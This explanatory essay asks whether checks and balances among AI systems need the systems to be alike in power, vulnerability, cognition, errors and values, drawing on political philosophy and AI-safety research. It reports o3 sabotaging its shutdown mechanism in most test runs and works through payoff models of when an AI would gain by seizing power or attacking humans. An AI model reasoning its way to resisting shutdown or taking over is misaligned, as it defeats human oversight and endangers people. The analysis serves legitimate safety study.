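# Whether checks and balances among AI systems require the systems to be alike

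## What checks and balances are, and what it means for AI systems to be alike

Checks and balances are arrangements in which several parties hold powers over one another, so that no party can do much harm without another having a chance to stop it. The idea comes from constitutional theory, where the parties are legislatures, executives and courts, and designers of AI systems have borrowed it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for company software, argues that because a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it) can make things up or drift from its objective, no component should be able to act on such an error alone. More ambitious proposals would have very powerful AI systems watch one another, because people may be unable to watch them. Constitution-writers could assume that all the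 parties were human. AI systems can differ from one another far more than officials do, or be far more alike, even exact copies, so it matters whether checks and balances depend on the parties being alike or different.

A firm might use three AI systems to approve its payments. The purchasing system proposes a payment to a supplier, the accounts system compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and the treasury system releases the money. No money leaves the bank unless all three approve. Any of them can also report another to the finance director, who can suspend the reported system. The danger is a bad payment, such as one to a supplier that does not exist, or one based on a real invoice on which a fraudster has changed the bank details.

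Finance departments already have this problem. A company that gives one AI access to email, procurement and payments can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity", according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026). Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* reports that COSO, the American body behind a widely used framework for internal controls, advises firms to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve.

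A *check* is a power one party has to detect, block or punish what another does. The accounts system has one, because it can refuse an invoice. A *balance of power* exists when no single party can overrule all the others together. The firm has a balance as long as the purchasing system cannot push a payment through against the other two, even if the three are not equally strong. *Mutual restraint* means that each party holds back because of how the others would respond. Checks can exist without restraint. The purchasing system might keep proposing false invoices, but the firm's money would be safe as long as the accounts system kept refusing them.

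In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that writers often fail to distinguish the reasons for separating powers, for having checks and balances, and for dispersing power generally. Separating powers means giving different jobs to different bodies. Powers can be separated without any checks if each body does its own job and has no say over anyone else's.

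### Checkers with the job, and rivals with a motive

A party may restrain another because someone gave it that job. Most current designs for AI systems work this way. In *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for economies of AI agents, the agents write the rules for the work, fixed software carries it out, and people adjudicate. Each branch constrains the other two, and people set the standards by which the scheme evaluates the agents. The three branches are very different from one another, which is a difficulty for the view that checks and balances require likeness. An assigned checker needs protection from those it checks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends, for instance, that the team tuning agents for performance have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion.

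A rival restrains others out of self-interest. If the treasury system gains whenever the purchasing system loses influence, it will look for false invoices without being told to. The science-fiction writer David Brin, quoted by the Foresight Institute, hopes for a similar arrangement on a much larger scale, with diverse AIs "holding each other to account." But rivals stop watching when the wrongdoing doesn't harm them, or when the wrongdoer offers them a share of the gains.

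Constitutional lawyers disagree about how much the power to check another branch of government achieves without a motive to use it. James Madison expected ambition to check ambition between the branches. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes wrote that the truth is "closer to the opposite", according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. In their article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", they argue that what matters is whether rival parties hold the branches. A legislature whose majority belongs to the president's party has every formal power to check the president but little motive to use it. An AI system with the authority to refuse payments could be in the same position.

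### How AI systems come to resemble one another

The simplest way for two AI systems to be alike is to be copies of one model. A developer trains a model once and runs as many copies as customers pay for, adding different instructions and tools to each. Buying from several vendors adds less variety than one might expect, because a few developers dominate the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through developers' programming interfaces, and points to the risk that many companies fail together.

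Models from different developers also learn from much of the same text. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 questions with many valid one-word answers to 105 models from more than twenty labs. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces such habits to pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from raw text. The researchers gave a model fresh from that stage about a thousand examples of how to answer questions, including thirty metaphors on unrelated topics, and it showed clear favourites at once. When they added an example likening time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison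 and still likened time to a river in 48% of its answers. The sandwich comparison took hold only after five to seven repetitions. The experiment used one small model, so its results are suggestive at best about the largest ones.

Some of the earlier evidence for sameness was weak. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' open-ended answers collapse into a few ideas. They found that much of the measured similarity was what any two answers to the same question have in common. Yet in their own sample of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 models by three developers, 80.5% used a river. This kind of evidence also differs from the payments case, because "oak" is a good answer. Habits of choice are some evidence of how models think, but only a little evidence of whether they make the same mistakes.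 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) does report, however, that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

Developers also train models on other models' output, usually by distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers. Labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Other companies distil labs' models without permission, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation of American models has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.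 China's commerce ministry replies that many American firms have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Both governments have an interest in the dispute, and neither accusation shows how alike the resulting models are. But *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes the lineage of current models as "already deeply entangled", so a firm that buys models from three vendors can't assume that their judgments are independent.

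### Five respects of likeness

"Alike" means little until one says in what. Five respects matter here:

- Power: what each system can do to the others and to the world, through its access, resources, authority and skill.
- Vulnerability: what each system stands to lose, and how easily others can take it away.
- Cognition: how each system takes in information and reasons from it.
- Errors: whether the systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.
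- Values: which outcomes each system's choices favour.

Similarity in how systems reason is easy to confuse with similarity in the errors they make. Two systems that reason differently will both approve a false invoice if both rely on the same forged delivery record. Two copies of one model can make different mistakes if both have the invoice but only one has the supplier's history.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude known as Claudius ran a small office shop, and a second AI system, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, had to approve all its financial decisions. The two systems were alike in cognition because they ran on the same underlying model, but the CEO had more power because it could overrule Claudius. After the CEO arrived, discounts fell by about 80%. But the CEO granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, tripled refunds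 and doubled store credits. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither system saw a problem until another member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic plausibly attributes the CEO's "deficiencies and blind spots" to the shared model, but it describes no trial of a CEO built on another developer's model, which might have been just as accommodating. It is also unclear what the right ratio of approvals to denials would have been. The onion contract is clearer evidence. The checker's full authority to refuse it did not help, because the checker could not see the problem and approved it.

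### The argument that likeness is required

One can build the case for likeness from what has to happen for one party to restrain another:

1. The checker must be able to notice the wrong.
2. The checker must be able to stop it or punish it.
3. The checker must prefer doing so to joining in.
4. The checked party must expect the response.
5. The checked party must mind the response.
6. Each of these holds only between similar parties.

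If all six are true, checks and balances fail among parties that are too different from one another. The first five are close to common sense. The argument depends mainly on the sixth, which combines five separate claims. An accounts system much simpler than the purchasing system would miss a clever fraud. A treasury system whose refusals the purchasing system could bypass would not stop anything. A checker that did not value honest books would have no reason to turn down a share of the proceeds. A purchasing system that could not predict how the others reason would not expect them to refuse, and one with nothing to lose would have no reason to be deterred by a report to the finance director.

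Even if one accepts every premise, the argument proves less than it first seems to, because expecting and minding matter only for mutual restraint. If the accounts system can block a payment, the payment stops whether or not the purchasing system foresaw the refusal or cared about it, so a firm that relies on blocking needs only the first three conditions. Punishment, however, protects the firm mainly by deterrence, which works by making a wrongdoer lose more than it gains. A world that relies on powerful AI systems fearing one another's retaliation therefore needs all five conditions.

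The sixth premise is also open to doubt at each point. *AgentCity* includes fixed programs that automatically freeze suspect activity by AI agents, although these programs are nothing like the agents in cognition. An old exchange recorded by the Foresight Institute bears on whether a party must be like the one checking it to mind the response. Michael Anissimov objected to Brin that many possible minds would lack the motives, evolved in human social groups, that make people care about belonging to a society. The reply was that AIs would not need such feelings, because the advantages of belonging would be too great for a rational agent to give up. If the reply is right, a party must have something to lose, but it need not be like the party that threatens to take it.

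### The argument that difference is required

The opposite argument starts from what a second system adds:

1. A second system adds protection only if it sometimes stops a wrong that the first would have let through or committed.
2. If it fails on the same cases as the first, it approves the first system's mistakes.
3. If it wants the same things as the first, it approves the first system's deliberate wrongs.
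4. So it adds protection only if it fails on different cases and wants different things.

Suppose each of the firm's three systems misses one bad payment in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same bad payment one time in a thousand. If they always miss the same ones, all three miss one in ten, and the firm has paid for two systems that add no protection. The requirement about wants is meant to prevent collusion, in which parties who should check one another act together at a third party's expense. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* says of software that separating the powers has value only if they cannot join forces to get around the policies.

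The weak point is the claim about the systems' goals. If the purchasing system's goal is to keep honest books but it makes mistakes, the firm needs an accounts system with the same goal. Sharing the first system's goals is dangerous only if those goals are bad or favour AI systems over the firm. People who are confident that the systems' values are good will therefore worry mostly about errors, while others will worry about shared goals as well.

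### Required, helpful or harmful

People who argue about whether checks need likeness often mean different things by "need". A likeness is *required* if checks fail without it, whatever else the designer does. It is *helpful* if it makes a check more likely to work but something else could replace it, and *harmful* if it makes the check less likely to work. A single working check between parties that lack a given likeness refutes the claim that it is required. Showing that it helps or harms takes a comparison, ideally between similar and dissimilar checkers on the same task.

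Likeness can help with one condition and harm another, so each kind of likeness has to be judged by the conditions it affects. Likeness in power affects whether the checker can stop or punish a wrong, for example whether the treasury system's refusal can hold against the purchasing system. Likeness in vulnerability affects whether the checked party minds being punished. Suspension might stop the purchasing system from achieving anything it works toward, or it might make no difference if the firm can start an identical copy a minute later. Likeness in cognition affects both noticing the wrong and expecting the response. It also tends to bring likeness in errors, which makes wrongs harder to notice because the accounts system then passes the same invoices that fooled the purchasing system. Likeness in values affects whether the checker would rather stop a wrong than join in. The two arguments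 conflict here, since one favors buying systems that share a commitment to honest books and the other favors buying systems with nothing to gain from each other's success.

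## Equal power

The case for likeness includes the claim that one party can restrain another only if the two are roughly equal in strength. Two classics of political philosophy that seem to support this claim support only a weaker one when read closely. The weaker claim is more useful for judging AI systems, because they are seldom equal.

### Hobbes and Hume on weak parties

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are by nature too nearly equal for any of them to be safe. He admitted that some are stronger or cleverer, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. A weak person therefore counts as an equal because of stealth and allies, and an AI system may have neither. If the purchasing system can read everything the accounts system writes, the accounts system can't plot in secret, and if it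 has no channel to the treasury system, it can't find an ally there.

Hobbes thought that equality leads to conflict rather than restraint. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to strike first. His remedy was a government strong enough to keep everyone in awe. The firm's bank plays a similar role on a small scale. It releases no money without three approvals, so the accounts system can stop a payment even if the purchasing system is much cleverer. Relative strength matters most when there is no higher authority to enforce the rules.

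The philosopher Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted. Hume thought justice existed because it was useful, and he saw no use for rules restraining the strong if the strong never suffer from breaking them. Humanity may not protect such creatures much. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow", meaning that we can sympathise with any creature but mostly act for those close to us.

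Hume says in his next paragraph that animals are plainly in the position of the weak creatures. Europeans' superiority over American Indians, he says, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them as towards animals, and Europeans then threw off justice and even humanity. If Hume is right, believing that others can't hold one to account is enough to end restraint, even if the belief is false. He adds that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in something like slavery, and that in many nations they do. Yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" of men by charm and persuasion, and to share in the rights of society. In Hume's account, women win over some of the men, so men can no longer use their combined strength against them, even though women remain weaker.

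### The coalition condition

Hobbes's weak parties gain strength by finding allies, while Hume's women draw members away from the opposing side. Neither case needs any two parties to be equal, and both fit a looser condition that no party may be stronger than the combined others who would actually unite against it. This condition is stricter than a balance of power, which counts the strength of all the others whether or not they would act.

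With only two parties, the condition amounts to equal power, because each has only the other to restrain it. I suspect equality seems necessary because people naturally picture two parties.

Three parties can differ greatly in strength and still check one another. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The two smaller ones have 60 together, enough to stop the largest, but neither can do it alone. If each acts against the largest with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other, both act 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The other two systems are easier to stop, because the largest can stop either of them by itself. The last column below shows what happens if a system's two rivals always make the same choice, as copies of one model might, and both act 80% of the time.

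| System's strength | Who must act to stop it | Chance, rivals deciding independently | Chance, rivals always deciding alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | both rivals | 64% | 80% |
| 35 | the system with 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | either rival | 96% | 80% |

Rivals that make decisions in similar ways are better at checking the strongest system, because stopping it takes all of them and they are more likely to all join. But similarity makes them worse at checking the weakest system, which one rival could stop alone, because if the first rival fails to act, a second that decides the same way will not act either.

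Three AI systems with strengths of 55, 25 and 20 cannot balance one another. The two weaker systems have a combined strength of 45, so they lose to the strongest even if they stay perfectly loyal to each other.

In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that small groups are fragile because a small addition to either side decides the outcome. He thought that no fixed number of allies is enough, and that we have to judge how many we need "by comparison with the enemy we fear." He also warned that a large group whose members each follow their own judgment can lose to a few who agree.

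A numerical example illustrates both warnings. If the largest system still has 40% of the power and twelve others have 5% each, nine of the twelve must combine to outweigh it. If each joins with probability 0.8, at least nine do so 79% of the time, compared with 64% for two large rivals. If the probability falls to 0.6, the twelve succeed only 23% of the time, compared with 36% for the two. The expected combined share of those that join is 48% in the first case and 36% in the second, and having more systems makes the actual share more likely to fall near the expected one. More systems therefore help if they are reliable enough and do harm otherwise. These probabilities are invented, and states have a mixed record of combining against a strong neighbour.

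*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies much the same idea to AI. It proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that cooperate against any system that tries to exploit or dominate the rest. The proposal is modeled on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which people join forces to resist a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks says the arrangement works as long as "one agent is not stronger than the rest combined" and would otherwise be useless. He worries that power among AI systems could follow a long-tailed distribution, with the most powerful systems holding most of it.

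The danger of unequal power depends on how many systems there are. Suppose the second system is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on. With three systems, the leader has 55% of the total power, so the other two can't stop it even together. With four, the leader has 48%, and its rivals can stop it only if all three act. If each acts with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all three act only 51% of the time.

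However, the strengths of several weaker systems may not add up to that of a stronger one. Ten people can lift what one cannot, but ten average chess players together don't play as well as a grandmaster. A weaker system may be able to spot a stronger one's mistakes, but several weaker systems may still all miss the same attack on their software. Where skill decides the contest, the strongest system can be safe from a coalition whose combined strength appears greater.

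In another way, the condition is too strict. Hume asked whether the weak can make the strong feel their resentment, which they can do without defeating them. The 45 can't stop the 55, but if they could destroy half of it while trying, the 55 might leave them alone. Whether it would depends on what it has to lose. H. L. A. Hart later considered this kind of vulnerability in a thought experiment about people whom nobody could injure.

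### When attack is easier than defence

So far a unit of strength has counted equally in attack and defence. Suppose instead that each unit of attacking strength can overcome *k* units of defence. A system with a share *s* of all strength can defeat all the others combined if *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*. So a balance is possible only if no system's share exceeds 1/(1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the limit is 50%. At 1.5 it falls to 40%, which puts the system with 40 exactly at the limit, and at 2 it falls to a third. Above 2, three systems can't balance even if they are equal, because whichever attacks first wins. This is close to Hobbes's state of nature, where equality gives everyone a reason to strike first. An advantage to the defender raises the limit. If *k* is 0.8, the system with 55 attacks with an effective strength of 44, and the other two, with 45, can just hold it off.

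Hendrycks notes that weapons have made people more equal in power, since a slight person with a pistol can defeat a much larger one. He doubts that the same would hold for AI systems, because there may be no good way to destroy highly robust ones. Easy attack can help the weak as well as the strong, as the pistol does, but the weak can use it to restrain the strong only if they survive long enough to attack.

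An AI system with a head start might attack before its rivals are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race to ask whether several highly capable, power-seeking AI systems would survive one another. In their simplest version, one system starts preparing an attack, and a second system later starts preparing a defence. The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the rival's lag plus the rival's defence time. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the rival starts 51 days late. The defence is ready on day 101, one day after the attack. If scarcer resources made both take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150 and the defence would be ready on day 126, so both systems would survive.

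If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is fatal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an illustration in which the lag is probably months but attacks and defences take days, and the probability that only one system survives is at least 92%. They also give some reason to expect fast attacks. An attacker needs only one unfixed hole in the defender's software. If each side has found one hole, the holes are probably different. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the holes does much better.

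But the same authors think that more systems would make an attack less attractive, because the leader would have to defeat every rival. Uncertainty about who is ahead would also help, since a system that might be behind has reason to defend itself before it attacks anyone. Differences in the systems' weak points would help too, because the leader would need separate attacks for rivals built differently, instead of using one flaw against every copy of a model. This favours difference, although the authors concede that a more varied population would also be harder to align with human interests.

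The model assumes that the systems don't bargain, which I think is its most doubtful assumption. The paper argues that a leader could take concessions from a weaker system and attack anyway. That is a real problem when nobody can enforce a deal, but the paper acknowledges that large gains from trade might give the leader enough reason to keep one.

### When attack pays

An AI system that could win an attack may still have no reason to launch one. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conjectures that if even one of several very capable AI systems has a "nonnegative incentive to seize power", it could destabilise the whole. To avoid that risk, every such system must expect to end up worse off if it tries. The conjecture extends a result about one AI and one human authority, and the paper offers no theorem for several AI systems.

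In the one-AI model, the system receives a reward of 1 at each step but faces a constant risk that people will shut it down. Suppose that risk is 1% per step and the system values each step at 99% of the one before. Staying cooperative is then worth about 50.25. Seizing power is worth 99 minus whatever the system loses in the takeover, because it never again risks being shut down. It therefore gains by seizing power unless those losses exceed 48.75. If people know this, they have reason to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace.

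In the model, a takeover always succeeds, but a balance of power is meant to make it fail. Suppose that a failed takeover ends with the system being shut down for good, and that making an attempt subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. An attempt is then better than cooperating only if its chance of success is above about 52%. In the earlier example of 40, 35 and 25, the two smaller systems stop the largest 64% of the time. An attempt would therefore succeed 36% of the time and be worth 34.6 to the largest system, less than the 50.25 it gets from cooperating. If each smaller system joined in stopping it with a probability of only 0.6, an attempt would be worth 62.4, and the largest system would make it. To deter the largest system, each smaller one needs to join with a probability of only about 0.7.

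Saklakov's conjecture is compatible with a balance of power. Saklakov says that controls which make a takeover likely to fail can turn the incentive negative, and a credible coalition could be one of those controls. Under the conjecture, the coalition must be credible against every system able to make a serious attempt. A system that badly wants power does not meet the conjecture's condition if it knows it has no chance of getting it.

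### How unequal the leading systems are in late 2026

The leading public models are fairly close in measured skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and combines the results into an index, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 61 each. If these scores measured strength, the leader would hold 35% of the three models' total, well within the coalition condition. Lower-ranked models are further behind. On a revised version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 53 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 34.

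The order also changes quickly. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the index. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, though only selected users had access to it. By mid-November, it ranked Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that a lead among the top developers can disappear within a couple of months. Whether that is short enough depends on how long an attack would take, which nobody knows.

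These scores are a poor guide to power because they don't measure how many copies a developer can run, what those copies can access, or how well they would do in a conflict. A five-point lead on a test index might mean a slight advantage in an attack or a decisive one.

They also leave out the strongest systems. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. This secrecy could encourage caution, since neither company's systems could be sure of being ahead. But it also makes a coalition harder to form, because the other systems can't tell which system they need to combine against or how much strength they would need. And if only these two companies have models of that strength, support from weaker systems may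 not be enough to decide a conflict between them. Restraint would then depend on the two companies' systems being nearly equal in strength, as it does for any pair.

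## Shared vulnerability

Vulnerability has to be judged separately from power, because a party that nobody can defeat may still have a great deal to lose, and a weak one may have almost nothing that others can take. A company with the world's largest data centres is powerful because of them, but they also make it a bigger target than a company with none. A treasury system that can stop any payment has power over the purchasing system, but if the treasury system loses nothing when the firm suspends it, the purchasing system has no leverage over it in return.

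### Hart's giant land crabs

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) asked what would happen to law if people could not injure one another. He imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could also extract food from the air by an internal chemical process. The shells would make rules against violence pointless. The food from the air would make rules of property pointless, since their minimum purpose is to let people grow food and keep it until they eat it. Such people might still have both kinds of rule, but they would not need them as we do. Hart thought that if a legal system for beings who can bleed and starve lacked these rules, there would be no point in its having any others.

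The story does not describe any crab as stronger than another, so equal power alone does not produce restraint. Hume's weak creatures could not hurt the strong, and Hart's crabs cannot hurt one another, so fear of the other party restrains no one in either case. The crabs do not need that fear because they are safe. Two AI systems that could not hurt each other might still be able to hurt people, who have no such protection, and neither system could punish the other for it.

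Hart's argument also assumes that people want to survive. Someone indifferent to death would have little use for a rule against killing. A threat therefore works only if others can harm something that the threatened party would mind losing. An AI system might have nothing that others can harm, or it might not mind the loss.

Hart also observed that our bodies change slowly enough for us to recognise one another as the same individuals over many years. He thought our whole social, moral and legal life depends on this fact, which could have been otherwise. For example, a court can punish last year's thief only if the thief still exists and somebody can identify them.

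Software can escape both of these conditions. Copying protects a system because deleting one copy leaves the others to pursue the same goals. Pausing weakens imprisonment as a punishment. Ten years in prison takes ten years out of a person's life, but a system paused for ten years and then restarted loses only whatever was time-sensitive. Merging makes guilt hard to assign. If a system that has committed fraud combines its memory with that of an innocent one, any punishment of the merged system falls on both. But every AI system needs chips and electricity, so even one with a thousand copies still depends on getting those supplies.

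A little evidence suggests that surviving copies affect how models behave. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The added text also stressed that the shutdown was permanent, though, so the wording may have mattered more than the copies. o3 also resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down rather than "yourself".

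Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), partly to give the models less reason to resist shutdown. If the promise works, it also makes shutdown a weaker punishment. A developer that wanted its systems to fear shutdown would choose the opposite policy.

### Losses of different kinds

Economists who study crime, following Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, hold that a threat deters a party if

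*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, *L* is what it would then lose, and *G* is what it would gain from the wrong. Both amounts are the party's own valuations. An AI system need not feel anything to have such valuations. It values computing access at 40 if it would give up 40 units of progress towards its goal to keep that access.

Suppose the purchasing system would gain 10 from a false invoice and has a 0.3 chance of being caught. If the penalty is losing computing access that it values at 40, its expected loss is 12, so the threat deters it, as it would at any chance of detection above 0.25. A second system has copies elsewhere that would carry on its work, so it would lose only 5 if it were shut down. Its expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the gain. Even certain detection would not deter it, because it would still gain 10 and lose only 5.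 Governments have a similar problem deterring armed groups that hold no territory.

The formula assumes that wrongdoers keep their gains even when caught. If the firm can also reverse the payment, the purchasing system profits only in the 70% of cases where nobody notices, so its expected gain falls from 10 to 7. The penalty needed to deter it then falls from just over 33 to just over 23. Blocking and punishing wrongdoing are therefore partial substitutes.

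The parties can be vulnerable to different penalties. A fine can deter a bank, prison can deter a person, and the loss of computing access can deter an AI system. The punisher also doesn't have to be vulnerable. A court can fine a company that cannot fine the court. Mutual restraint requires vulnerability on both sides, but one system could have computing power at stake and the other its customers, as long as each stands to lose enough compared with what it could gain.

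Vulnerability of the same kind still makes *L* easier to judge. People know that prison is a serious threat because they would hate it themselves. By contrast, a firm that puts a system's loss from shutdown at 40, when it is really 5, will rely on a threat that does nothing. But the same kind of vulnerability can also weaken a threat. If two systems run in the same data centre, neither can cut off the other's electricity without losing its own, so each may doubt that the other would do it.

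### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes making AI systems vulnerable by giving them legal rights. The proposal concerns systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the owner. The system can foresee this, so it has reason to disable people first.

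Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for the basic result.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other |
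| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

Threatening AI systems with harsher punishment does not change this, because they already expect people to shut them down. In the deterrence condition, *L* is close to zero for a party that expects to lose everything anyway. Hart said something similar about people denied a legal system's basic protections, but he thought they still had fear as a reason to obey, which the AI systems in this model lack.

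A right not to be deleted would help less than one might expect. Suppose people promise not to delete AI systems but still make them work almost entirely for human purposes. The systems will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual attack. People will prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack causes greater losses and leaves only 3,999. People would also lose by honouring such a right and gain nothing from it, so the systems would have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring it.

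Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries work differently, because trade benefits both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Courts can enforce bargains of this size, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to take over the world, because a takeover would leave no court to do so. With these rights, the system has property and future trades to lose, and the law can take them away in proportion to the offence.

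The model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. With discounting, no number of trades is enough unless the parties are very patient, although Salib and Goldstein say that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 99.9% of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 required. Peace is the better choice only if each trade keeps more than 99.94% of the value of the last. With daily trades, that allows the parties to discount the future by about 20% a year, which is fairly generous. With monthly trades, it allows less than 1% a year. A small chance in each round that the relationship will end has the same effect as discounting. The proposal therefore needs trade to be frequent or to grow in value, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to grow.

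Even when trade is worth more than conquest, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, it is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will attack is less than 50%. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

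War also destroys things that both sides want. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, while peace would save the other 20%, which they could divide so that both do better. If one side had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% and the other 8%, but peace would still save 20%. Greater power gets a side a better deal, but both sides have a reason to make a deal because they are vulnerable to the losses from war.

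The most serious objection is that rights could remove the vulnerability they were meant to create. An AI system could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until nobody could threaten it. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could attach duties to the rights. It could forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and base penalties on how much a breach helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also keep some threats in reserve, such as a mechanism to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm AI systems much more than people.

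Salib and Goldstein also reply that a system dangerous enough for rights to matter would attack immediately if it had none, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. They concede that a later conflict could be more destructive. Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is otherwise close to certain. If developers can keep a system under control by other means, giving it wealth creates a new danger while removing little of the existing one. Salib and Goldstein answer that money alone would not make a system dangerous if people could reliably control it, but they admit that it will be hard to know when people are about to lose that control.

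The vulnerability would last only as long as AI systems needed something from people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It might be better than people at every task and still hire them to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. But if it lacked energy, which people also need to stay alive, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

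### Finding the system responsible

If an AI system owns property, a court can take it, but the court must first work out which system is liable. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a household that asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from other developers and send out agents that disappear when the job is done. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive to say that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear how many AI actors were involved, let alone which was at fault.

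*How to Count AIs* separates two tasks. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification picks out the AI actor itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty can influence what it does. The paper uses a story about twins, Anna and Betty, to show why goals matter. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, the blame does not deter her. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can seize them, so the law has to punish both.

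If the seventeen copies all want only that the job gets done, they are in effect one party, and deleting one copy barely hurts it. But they are seventeen parties if each wants to do the job itself, and then punishing the wrong one deters nobody. An observer can't easily tell which is true, because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. A long-running agent can also have its model, instructions and memory replaced one after another, until nothing is left of the system that committed the offence.

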